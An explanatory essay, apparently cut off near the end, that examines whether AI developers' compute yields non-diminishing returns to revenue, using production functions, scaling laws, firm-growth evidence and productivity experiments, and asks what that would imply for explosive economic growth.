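# Whether access to large amounts of compute raises firm growth without diminishing returns, and what that would say about explosive economic growth

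## The question and the argument behind it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) claim that their revenue rises in step with the computing power, or compute, they acquire. Reviewing the years 2023 to 2025, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, wrote that revenue "directly tracks available compute" (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, told prospective shareholders in 2026 that its customers want more than its compute can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

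If compute raises firm growth without diminishing returns, the thousandth unit of compute earns a firm as much as the tenth did. This is a much stronger claim than that a company selling the use of large computers will usually earn more when it has more of them. It would surprise economists, because the standard theory of growth expects the return to any one input to fall as a firm or country acquires more of it. This is a large part of why rich countries cannot grow much faster simply by investing more. If compute were an exception, the whole economy might grow many times faster than it does today. This raises the question of whether the fast growth of firms rich in compute could be an early sign of such a change.

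### Compute, output and diminishing returns

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* defines compute as the specialised chips, data centres and power that companies need to train AI models and to run them for customers. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and running it means answering customers' requests. Companies measure compute in operations, hours of chip time, money spent, or gigawatts of electrical power that their data centres can draw. The choice of measure can affect whether returns appear to diminish. Newer chips carry out more operations per watt and per dollar, so a firm that triples its gigawatts while it renews its chips has more than tripled its operations. A return that looks constant per gigawatt may therefore be falling per operation.

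To describe how inputs become output, economists use a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The best-known form is

Y = A K^a L^(1-a)

Y is output over some period. K is capital, which here includes compute as well as machines and buildings. L is labour. A is productivity, which covers everything that lets one producer get more than another from the same inputs, such as better technology or management. The exponent a, which is between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to capital. If a is 0.5, one per cent more capital raises output by about half a per cent.

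The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when other inputs are held fixed. An input has diminishing returns when its marginal product falls as the producer uses more of it.

For example, a workshop has four workers making chairs, with a = 0.5 and A = 10. The owner buys machines one at a time and hires no more workers.

| Machines | Chairs per week | Chairs added by the last machine |
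|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 5.4 |

The fourth machine is as good as the first, but it adds only about a quarter as much output because the same four people now have to divide their time among four machines. If the owner goes on to eight machines, output rises to about 57 chairs, or to 80 if she also hires four more workers. A school economics textbook from Macmillan uses the example of a ten-acre farm, where each additional worker has a smaller share of the land to work with. Its definition of diminishing returns stresses the condition that the quantity of *all other inputs* stays fixed.

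Most of the problems with the AI companies' claim come from that condition. If the workshop doubled its machines and its workers together, output would rise exactly in step with machines, and somebody who counted only the machines might wrongly conclude that returns to them had stopped diminishing. Similarly, an AI developer that triples its compute in a year may also hire engineers, sign up customers and release better models. Its revenue could therefore rise in step with compute even if compute has ordinary diminishing returns.

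### Accumulation and explosive growth

Growth over many years depends on which inputs a producer can build up from its own output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call an input accumulable if reinvesting output can raise its stock. Machines and compute are accumulable, but the human workforce largely is not. One firm can hire workers away from another, but this does not enlarge a country's workforce. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language companion to their paper, describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in line with the economy. Capital and technology can, although technology takes labour to produce. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, counts labour among the inputs that were accumulable over the last ten thousand years. For most of that time more output could support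 more people, but this link broke with the demographic transition, when families in richer societies began to have fewer children.

Suppose that every 20 chairs of the workshop's weekly output pay for one new machine a year. If the number of workers stays at four, output grows by 41 per cent in the first year, 31 per cent in the second and 24 per cent in the third, and growth keeps slowing after that. Now suppose that the machines need no workers and that each adds 20 chairs a week, as the first one did. Output then doubles every year, for as long as the owner keeps reinvesting and people keep buying chairs. The reinvestment rule is the same in both cases, so the difference in growth comes from diminishing returns.

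Economists who think something like this could happen to the world economy call it explosive growth. The threshold is a convention. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) sets it at 30 per cent a year, which would double the world economy every two or three years. Since 1900 the economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Erdil and Besiroglu use a slightly stricter definition, in which world output must exceed its highest level in any earlier year by 30 per cent, so a rebound from a disaster does not count. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) had earlier examined, under the name "singularity", the idea that computing and AI will cross some boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply.

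### The argument in five premises

At the end of her post Friar describes AI as becoming "a foundation for the global economy". She offers no forecast of how fast that economy will grow. To get from the revenue of a few companies to explosive growth takes five premises:

1. Firms that acquire much more compute grow fast.
2. The gain from each added unit of compute does not fall as firms add more.
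3. The compute causes the growth.
4. What holds for these firms holds for the economy as a whole.
5. An economy in which it holds is entering explosive growth.

The argument needs all five premises, although most of them can be partly true. Returns might fall slowly, for example, or compute might cause only a third of a firm's growth. If one premise fails outright, the growth of these firms is no longer evidence of explosive growth, but explosive growth could still happen. The case that Erdil and Besiroglu examine rests on AI that can replace human workers across most of the economy, not on what OpenAI earned per gigawatt in 2025.

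Company accounts are directly relevant to whether firms with much more compute grow fast, but they have two defects as evidence. First, OpenAI published its comparison of compute and revenue during a large funding round, as The Decoder pointed out, when it had an incentive to present the link as strong. Second, there is selection bias, because AI developers attract attention because they grew, while firms that bought many chips and found no customers are harder to find in the record. A fairer sample would include ordinary firms that bought computers, cloud services (computing power rented over the internet) or AI tools, whether or not they benefited.

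It is harder to tell from the same accounts whether the gain per added unit of compute falls. That requires comparing added revenue with added compute over successive periods, not just the totals. Shortages complicate this further. A firm is compute-constrained when its customers want more service than its computing capacity can supply, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have described themselves in roughly those terms. In April 2026 Friar said that OpenAI was passing up some business opportunities because it lacked the capacity, according to Exame's *OpenAI recusa projetos por falta de capacidade computacional em 2026* (2026). A firm with unmet demand can sell the service from a new unit of compute immediately at the current price, so the gain per unit can stay level until that demand is met. Figures from years of shortage cannot show what happens to the gain after that.

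The yearly totals also leave open whether more compute caused revenue to grow. Friar wrote that OpenAI "firmly" believes more compute would have brought faster adoption and more revenue, which is a counterfactual claim. In the same post she described a loop in which adoption brings in revenue and "revenue funds the next wave of compute". If only this half of the loop operated, with customers arriving first and the company renting capacity to serve them, revenue and compute would still rise together, and the yearly totals might look the same. A better model could also produce the pattern by attracting customers and persuading investors to pay for more chips in the same year.

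If a firm buys compute before it grows, that is only weak evidence that the compute caused the growth, because a firm that expects to grow will order compute in advance either way. Friar notes that OpenAI has to commit to capacity years ahead, so capacity sometimes exceeds use, but she also says that it commits the money in response to signs of demand. More useful evidence comes from cases in which compute, or the money to buy it, reached some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to their prospects, because researchers can then compare firms that were otherwise alike. A lottery for grants would create such a case, and a data centre that opened late because of a construction fault might too.

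Even a well-established causal effect of compute on firm growth may not carry over to the whole economy. A firm can grow by taking sales from its competitors, which economists call business stealing, and then the economy gains much less than the firm does, perhaps nothing. A firm can also grow by hiring workers and renting chips that other firms would have used, but not all firms can do this at once. If they all tried to triple their compute in the same year, chip and electricity prices would rise and many firms would not get the compute they wanted. The relevant evidence comes from studies that follow a growing firm's competitors as well as the firm itself, and from statistics on whole industries and countries.

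Nordhaus has a more general reason to doubt that advances in computing will carry over to the whole economy. He points out that consumers still need goods such as food, which electronics cannot replace, and that most goods and services still take labour, energy and natural resources to produce. He thinks the effect on growth depends on how easily information can substitute for those other inputs and goods. If it substitutes easily, cheaper computing raises growth, perhaps very fast, but if it does not, further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering to the economy.

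The last inference, from an economy without diminishing returns to explosive growth, rests mostly on theory. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* distinguishes two cases in which output is proportional to the capital stock and labour no longer limits it. Growth is steady while technology stands still, and it speeds up once technology advances. The steady rate can be low. The workshop without workers doubled its output every year because its machines were cheap. If each machine had cost thirty times as much, the workshop would have grown by about 3 per cent a year, still without diminishing returns.

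The answer therefore depends a good deal on whether AI also speeds up research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, describes a model in which a stock of AI workers raises output directly, by helping to produce goods and services, and indirectly, by supporting research and development. Models like this can show what would have to be true for growth to explode. To measure whether those conditions are emerging, Nordhaus proposed tests that would let economists keep a "running scoreboard". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows several such measures, including productivity growth, interest rates and the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers.

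## What it means for returns not to diminish

The claim that each added unit of compute earns as much as the last is easy to misread in yearly totals, so it needs an exact form. The compute elasticity of revenue is the percentage change in revenue that goes with a one per cent change in compute:

e = d ln R / d ln C

R is a firm's revenue over a year and C is the compute it used that year. The estimate of e between two years is the logarithm of revenue's growth factor divided by the logarithm of compute's growth factor. If compute triples and revenue doubles, e is ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63.

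Marginal revenue per compute dollar is added revenue divided by added compute spending over the same period. A firm that spends $4 billion more on compute than last year and takes in $6 billion more has a marginal revenue of $1.50 per compute dollar. Spending should mean the yearly cost of having the compute, because a firm that buys its chips outright pays in one year for chips that it will use for several years.

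If e is the same at every scale, revenue is R = B C^e, where B is a constant and C is compute, and an extra unit of compute adds e times the average revenue per unit. When e is below 1, each extra unit adds less revenue than the one before. When e is 1, each unit adds the same amount, so revenue is proportional to compute. When e is above 1, each unit adds more than the one before. Doubling compute multiplies revenue by 1.41 when e is 0.5, by 2 when e is 1 and by 2.30 when e is 1.2.

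Returns to scale, by contrast, describe what happens to output when all inputs rise in the same proportion. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), which models AI progress as the output of capital and labour, assumes constant returns to scale while giving each input an exponent below 1. The chair workshop had the same combination. Suppose instead that compute has an exponent of 1 and staff an exponent of 0.2. Doubling both would multiply output by about 2.3. Non-diminishing returns to compute therefore require either increasing returns to scale or other inputs that no longer affect output, and either is a demanding condition for any business.

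### Steady growth with diminishing returns

Take a firm whose revenue in billions of dollars is R = C^0.7, and let its compute triple every year.

| Year | Compute (units) | Revenue ($ billion) | Added revenue per added unit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 3 | 2.16 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.66 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 27 | 10.05 | 0.30 |

The firm's revenue multiplies by about 2.16 every year, even though the return on an added unit of compute falls by 28 per cent a year. Growth stays steady because the firm adds three times as many units each year as the year before.

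Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) make the same point more generally in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, using a production function in which computing power has its own exponent, γ. If computing power grows at a constant rate v, it contributes a constant γv to the growth rate of output. This holds for any positive γ, however small, so steady growth alone does not rule out a very small return to compute.

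They then estimated γ in five fields, measuring the computing power each field used rather than the money it spent. The chess and Go results use Elo, a rating of playing strength.

| Field | Growth in computing power per year | Gain from ten times more computing power | Exponent γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 38% | 242 Elo points | 0.05 |
| Go programs | 95% | 246 Elo points | 0.05 |
| US weather forecasts | 51% | error three days ahead falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 0.02 to 0.04 |
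| Protein folding | 145% | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 0.04 |
| Oil exploration at BP | 70% | drilling success rises by 43 percentage points | 0.11 |

Taken literally, an exponent of 0.05 means doubling the score takes about a million times more compute. For comparison, Thompson and colleagues cite estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output. Despite the small exponent, computing power accounted for 49 to 94 per cent of the variation in performance in their data, because it increased so much every year.

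The exponents describe scores, so they are not compute elasticities of revenue. The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so a percentage change in a rating has no fixed meaning. A small gain in a score can also be worth a lot of money. The paper cites an average cost of about $650 million for an offshore well, so an oil company might pay heavily for a slightly better guess about where to drill. Some of the evidence is also limited. The protein estimate rests on five models, and BP was the only one of four oil companies with enough trustworthy data. When the researchers compared changes between successive observations instead of long trends, the chess gain dropped from 242 points to 93, and the weather result held only for forecasts three days ahead. These problems don't affect the arithmetic, which applies to revenue as much as to chess.

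### Averages, prices and better models

Revenue per unit of compute is an average over all the compute a firm has, so it can rise while the return on new units falls. Suppose a firm uses its first unit of compute mostly to train a model and earns $1 billion. With two units it earns $11 billion, with three $19 billion and with four $26 billion. Average revenue per unit rises from $1 billion to $5.5 billion, $6.3 billion and $6.5 billion, but the second unit adds $10 billion, the third $8 billion and the fourth $7 billion. McGraw Hill's *Marginal and average product* proves that the slope of the average equals the marginal product minus the average product, divided by the quantity of the input. A new unit therefore raises the average whenever it earns more than the average, even if it earns less than the unit before it.

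The elasticity can mislead in the same way, because it equals marginal revenue divided by average revenue. Between three and four units, this firm's e is about 1.09, although its returns are already diminishing. The elasticity can also be below 1 when returns are constant. A company that earns $10 billion from advertising and $2 billion from each unit of compute has constant returns to compute, but its e at five units is only 0.5. An elasticity of 1 separates diminishing from increasing returns only if e is the same at every scale.

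Spending on compute can also grow at a different rate from the quantity of compute. Suppose that every year the price of an operation halves while a firm's compute spending and revenue both double. Measured in dollars, e is 1, but the firm has four times as many operations each year, so e per operation is 0.5. Marginal revenue per compute dollar stays level because the revenue from an extra operation falls exactly as fast as its price. That is good enough for the firm's investors, but the constant return depends on progress in chipmaking and would end when that progress did. In a chip shortage, measuring in dollars understates e instead. If prices rise by half, a firm that triples its spending only doubles its compute, and if its revenue also doubles, e is 0.63 per dollar but 1 per operation.

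Thompson and colleagues measured computing power because most earlier studies of information technology had measured spending. In computer chess, the two diverged widely. Hardware costs peaked in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov, and then fell while computing power kept growing. A study based on spending would have shown chess programs improving as investment fell.

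Revenue, the other side of the ratio, is price times quantity, so it can grow faster or slower than output. If a firm doubles its compute but can answer only 70 per cent more requests, and customers who are short of service accept a price 18 per cent higher, revenue doubles and returns look constant. If doubling the compute does double the answers, but the firm has to cut its price by a quarter to sell them all, revenue rises by half and e is 0.58, even though the physical return has not diminished.

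Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson's *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* examined industries where each producer's prices and quantities could be observed separately. Producers with high physical productivity tended to charge less, while those with high productivity measured in revenue tended to charge more. Revenue therefore reflects the strength of demand as well as efficiency. It can also miss improvements in quality, because a better model sold at the old price may give customers much more without raising revenue. Revenue is the relevant measure of a firm's ability to buy more chips, but economic growth has to be measured by output.

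The most serious confusion, for AI at least, comes from improvement in the models themselves. Go back to the firm with R = C^0.7 and suppose that better algorithms raise its revenue at any given amount of compute by 39 per cent a year. Compute triples each year and so does revenue. A line through the yearly points shows an elasticity of exactly 1, although in every single year the firm's returns to compute have an elasticity of 0.7. In general, the slope of such a line is

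measured slope = e + (ln growth in B) / (ln growth in C)

where B is now the revenue the firm would earn from one unit of compute, given that year's algorithms. The yearly points lie on different curves, and the line through them is not any of those curves. Macmillan's textbook draws the same thing for a farm. With twenty acres in place of ten, the whole output curve lies higher and each worker adds more, but returns to labour still diminish along it.

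Chess shows how large these shifts can be. According to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program running on a single desktop machine from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue reached it with far more computing power. Curves can also shift down, as when BP's drilling success at a given amount of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out. The raw figures would therefore have understated the return to computing.

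It is less clear whether a shift of this kind should count towards the return to compute. AI developers use compute to find better models, so the gain counts as a delayed return to a firm's compute if that compute produced the improvement, but not if the improvement came from published research or newly hired staff. Yearly totals do not separate these cases, and even Thompson and colleagues credit computing power jointly with the algorithm changes needed to use it.

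### Gibrat's law

Gibrat's law, which Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931, holds that a firm's growth rate is independent of its size. In any one industry, a large firm is as likely as a small one to grow by, say, 10 per cent in a year. A firm that grows as fast at $20 billion of revenue as it did at $2 billion is therefore doing roughly what the law predicts.

The law is compatible with diminishing returns to each input on its own, because growing firms increase their inputs together. *Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2010) points out that retail chains expand mainly by opening new stores. Crowding more shelves into an existing store would soon stop being profitable, but the hundredth store comes with its own building and staff and may earn as much as the tenth.

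Gibrat's law is a rough tendency. Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik surveyed about 60 studies in *Gibrat's Law* and concluded that the evidence neither confirms the law in general nor systematically rejects it. It holds best among the largest firms and in some service industries. The results depend heavily on whether researchers count firms that closed. One of the surveyed studies, by Evans, followed American manufacturers that survived from 1976 to 1980 and found that growth fell with size in 89 per cent of industries. Acs and Audretsch included closures over the same years and found no significant difference in average growth between size classes in 60 per cent of industries. Small firms that survive grow quickly, but many close, so a sample of survivors overstates how fast small firms grow on average.

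Age explains much of the remaining link between size and growth. Haltiwanger and colleagues used more than 70 million yearly observations of American firms from 1992 to 2005, measuring size by jobs. Small firms seemed to grow faster, but the researchers found no systematic link between size and growth once they accounted for age. Young firms are the exception. The survivors grow fastest in their first five years, while closures in those years destroy about 47 per cent of the jobs that start-ups create. *Scaling behavior in economics* and *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true?* both report that growth rates fluctuate less in large firms than in small ones, which is another departure from Gibrat's law.

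So undiminished percentage growth in a large AI developer is not an anomaly by itself. The speed is unusual, but how fast a firm grows is a separate question from whether its returns diminish, as the firm with R = C^0.7 shows. A young developer may also still be in the phase when surviving firms grow fastest. The American data include almost no young firms with more than 10,000 employees to compare it with.

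### The pattern that would count

Returns to compute do not diminish between two levels, C₀ and C₁, if the revenue from one more unit never falls as the firm moves from the lower level to the higher:

d²R / dC² ≥ 0 for every C from C₀ to C₁

C is a number of operations, not dollars or gigawatts, and R is revenue at a constant price for service of a given quality. Other inputs stay fixed, as do the algorithms available to the firm, except for improvements produced by its own added compute. If the elasticity is the same at every scale, the condition reduces to e being at least 1. In real firms, some of the factors held fixed here always change, so a researcher has to estimate and remove the effects of those changes.

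*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) offers a simple version of the comparison for firms' exposure to AI, meaning the share of their work that AI could do. It splits firms at the middle of the range and tests whether productivity gains rise less steeply in the upper half than in the lower. The equivalent for compute would be to compare the revenue added by each extra unit in the two halves of the range. So far Agyekum has tried the method only on artificial data for 20,000 invented firms, where it detected the diminishing returns built into the data in 93 per cent of trials. A test with a much lower detection rate could easily miss diminishing returns, so its failure to find them would be only weak evidence that returns don't diminish.

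The test has to cover a wide range of compute, because mild diminishing returns are hard to detect over a narrow one. With e at 0.9, the revenue from an extra unit falls by only 7 per cent when compute doubles, which the noise in a firm's accounts could hide. It falls by 21 per cent over a tenfold increase and by half over a thousandfold one. A tenfold increase is therefore a sensible minimum, and part of it should come after the firm has served the customers who were waiting for capacity. A firm that passed this test between 10 and 100 units of compute would have non-diminishing returns over that range, but its thousandth unit might still earn less.

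## How computing power turns into output and revenue

An AI developer uses compute to serve customers, train models and do research. Chips that serve customers earn money the same day. Chips that train a model earn nothing until the company releases it, and chips that run experiments may pay off a year later or never. The return on a firm's total compute therefore depends on how the firm divides its chips among these uses.

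That division can shift quickly. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose 3.8 times but its spending on serving customers rose only 2.3 times, according to figures that Tom's Hardware took from the company's filing. Serving's share of the total fell from at most 44 per cent to at most 27 per cent. Most of the rest went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. All these uses draw on one shared pool of chips, so a company with customers waiting could raise revenue for a while without new compute by moving chips from research to serving.

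Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and other research.

### Serving customers

Epoch AI points out that a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips to train, but one running copy needs only a few dozen. With the same model and type of chip, a firm with twice as many chips can therefore run twice as many copies and answer about twice as many requests. Returns to serving are close to constant when measured in requests answered.

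Returns to compute can appear to be increasing when measured over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the industry's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while the computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Output per unit of compute therefore rose by about 77 per cent. This rise is a shift of the whole curve relating output to compute, so the elasticity of 1.6 implied by the two growth figures does not measure the return to adding compute at a given time.

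Even if each added chip can serve as many requests as the last, it brings in as much revenue only while demand exceeds capacity, which may not be the case all day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic ran training on some of its Amazon chips in the evening and paused it during the day, when customers' requests increased. As capacity catches up with demand, an added chip serves paying customers for fewer hours of the day, so the revenue it brings in falls gradually, starting with the quiet hours.

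Once nobody is waiting, the firm has to find new uses for its service or cut the price. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. If output is proportional to serving compute, then

e = 1 − 1/ε

Doubling the chips that serve customers raises revenue by 59 per cent if ε is 3 and by 41 per cent if ε is 2. If ε is 1, revenue does not rise at all, because the lower price cancels the gain from selling more. Revenue stays proportional to compute only if the firm can keep selling more at the same price, which requires demand to keep growing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* treats this as an open question for Anthropic, whose revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Demand for its products may be nearing saturation, or the slowdown may be temporary.

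### Training better models

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until it predicts text well. Researchers score the predictions by their loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the amount of compute. Some of these trends held across a more than ten-million-fold range.

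In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) then trained more than 400 models to find the best use of a given amount of compute. They concluded that developers should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher after training on four times as much text with the same amount of compute. It was also much cheaper to run.

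The formula that came out of this work, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examines, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text, while A and B are constants. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, and both exponents are about 0.35. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore multiply N and D by √10 each, and the part of the loss above E changes by a factor of

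(√10)^(−0.35) = 10^(−0.175) ≈ 0.67

Increasing compute tenfold removes a third of the reducible loss. The next tenfold increase removes a third of what is left but takes ten times as much added compute, so each added unit reduces the loss by about a fifteenth as much as before. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute.

Training therefore has steeply diminishing returns when measured by loss. Nobody has fully explained why loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pattern may break down beyond the range developers have tried. The report adds that scaling laws predict technical measures, not economic value. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5, for example, although the model had improved about as much as the laws predicted.

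Customers care less about loss, which is an abstract quantity, than about whether the answers are right. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on a broad test called MMLU-Pro. It separated the effect of training compute from progress shared by the whole field, the advantages of particular developers and the peculiarities of single models. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, by 0.79. The table applies this result to a model that starts with half its answers right, alongside the loss formula.

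| Training compute | Reducible loss | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 67 | 69% |
| 100 | 45 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 91% |

The effect of a tenfold increase was smaller for large models. Among the major developers' models, it was 1.10 in the half with less training compute and 0.47 in the half with more, although each half has only 61 models. Agyekum proposed the same kind of comparison for firms, between the lower and upper halves of a range.

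Compute still accounts for most of the performance of leading models, because developers increased it so much. Mertens and colleagues put its share at 80 to 90 per cent. The best model at the end of the period, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best one at the start, Llama 2 70B, and scored 85 per cent, compared with 30 per cent. Technique matters far more for less capable models. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold, and two models from the same company could differ by a factor of more than 40 in compute efficiency.

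The compute figures for the largest commercial models are outside estimates, but scaling remained the main driver when the researchers left these models out. They also excluded reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers models up to 2026 and estimates the highest score attainable at each level of initial training compute, using a curve that flattens at the top. On four of six tests, a curve fitted to earlier models also described later ones well. In mathematics, the highest attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising, so something other than initial training compute was improving the models.

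### Training once and running many copies

Diminishing returns to training do not settle the return to a developer's compute as a whole. The firm trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, so an improvement in the model raises the output of every chip that serves customers. Epoch AI argues that this gives increasing returns to total compute. Write output as f(T, I), where T is the compute spent on training the model and I the compute spent on running it. The argument then has three steps:

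1. Running twice as many copies of the same model produces twice as much output, so f(T, I) = g(T) · I for some function g.
2. A developer can use x times less training compute and get the same output by using x^c times more compute to run the model. So f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c), where c is a constant.
3. Setting x equal to T gives f(1, I · T^c), which by the first step equals g(1) · I · T^c.

Output is proportional to I · T^c, where I is the compute used to run a model and T is the compute used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Suppose c is 1 and a developer spends 10^26 operations on training a model and another 10^26 on running it. Doubling either amount raises total compute by 50% and doubles output. Doubling both amounts doubles total compute and quadruples output.

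The weak point is the assumption that c is constant. One way to trade training for serving is overtraining, in which a developer trains a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a small model takes less compute to run. The loss formula can be used to compare smaller models with one that has the best balance of parameters and text. A model half the size takes roughly half as much compute to run and reaches the same loss with about 25 per cent more training compute. A model a quarter of the size needs 4.1 times the original training compute, and a model an eighth of the size cannot reach that loss on any amount of text. So c is about 3 for the first halving and about 0.6 for the second.

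Developers have other techniques, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers. Epoch AI says that even combined, these techniques typically cover only a few orders of magnitude, but that its argument does not need an unlimited trade-off between training and serving compute. A firm that raises both together keeps their ratio roughly constant, so the trade-off only has to hold near that ratio. There is still a ceiling, because no chip can produce a piece of text with less than about one operation, and for any given task, training beyond some amount brings no meaningful improvement. Epoch AI therefore expects increasing returns for "some number of doublings" but does not say how many.

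The argument also sets prices aside. If output has an elasticity of 1 + c with respect to total compute, and the firm has to cut its price to sell more, the elasticity of revenue is

e = (1 + c)(1 − 1/ε)

With c at 1 and ε at 2, e is exactly 1. A developer's revenue could therefore grow in proportion to its compute because increasing physical returns and falling prices happened to offset each other. If ε were 1.5, e would be 0.67. The train-once argument is a good reason, and one that most inputs lack, to think that non-diminishing returns are possible over some range. It doesn't establish how long that range is, and a developer near the ceiling for its main product would have to find harder tasks for its models.

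### Better models in human hands

Many customers use a model to help with their own work, and what they will pay depends partly on how much a better model helps. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) measured this with 300 professional translators, who together translated 1,800 short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. He randomly assigned each translator to one of 13 language models trained with different amounts of compute, or to a control group without AI. Experienced translators graded the translations, and participants earned a bonus for good grades.

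For every tenfold increase in the model's training compute, the translators took 12.3 per cent less time, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations and they earned 16.1 per cent more per minute. The same increase cut the time taken by 21.1 per cent for the slower half of the translators and by 4.9 per cent for the faster half. Translators were randomly assigned to models, so differences between translators cannot easily explain the result. But the models may also have differed in ways other than compute, and their training compute spanned only slightly more than two orders of magnitude.

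As an exponent, 16.1 per cent per tenfold increase is about 0.06, in the same range as the exponents that Thompson and colleagues found for chess, weather forecasts and oil exploration. In the train-once argument, ten times the training compute makes every serving chip ten times as productive if c is 1. The gain in the experiment is much smaller because each text still needs a translator, who is a fixed input like the four workers in the chair workshop, whereas Epoch AI's formula includes no people.

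*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali's second paper, reports a larger experiment that shows the human limit more directly. Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models, or none, for tasks that took 26 minutes on average. Having a model raised base earnings per minute by 81 per cent, and each year of progress in the models cut task time by a further 8 per cent. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6 per cent less task time, half the effect in the translation study, but the estimate is so imprecise (p ≈ 0.31) that the true effect could be zero. Merali attributes 56 per cent of the yearly gain to compute and 44 per cent to better algorithms, but that split relies on the same imprecise estimate.

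He also measured quality. When the models did analytical and writing tasks alone, their grades rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. When people did the same tasks with the models' help, the average grade stayed at about 4.3 whichever model they used. People improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. Most participants came from an online research platform and used a plain chat window, so a firm that organised its work around the models might do better. But if customers edit away most of the improvement, a developer will struggle to charge for it. The return to training compute could therefore depend on whether customers let the models work alone.

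### Compute and researchers

Laboratories use research compute to run experiments that lead to better training methods. The return on that compute depends on whether they also need more researchers to make use of it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise compute per researcher when researchers become one per cent more expensive relative to compute. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

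Suppose that compute and researchers have equal weight in a standard formula for research effort, where σ measures how easily one can replace the other, and that a laboratory raises its research compute a hundredfold with the same staff. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises about 35 times, and further compute keeps adding effort at a nearly constant rate. If σ is 1, effort rises 10 times and the return keeps falling. If σ is 0, effort does not rise, because nobody is available to use the extra chips.

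Early evidence came from computer vision. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) compared image-recognition and object-detection models published between 2012 and 2021. One per cent more compute was associated with 0.11 to 0.25 per cent more research output, and one per cent more human capital, which they inferred from researchers' publication records, with 0.25 to 0.35 per cent more. Their estimates of σ were close to 1. Compute had clearly diminishing returns in this field, and doubling both compute and human capital would have raised output by much less than 100 per cent.

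Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for four leading AI developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one firm in one year. Their baseline specification measures research compute in operations and gives a σ of 2.58. Their alternative measures it by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the firm's largest models, and gives −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

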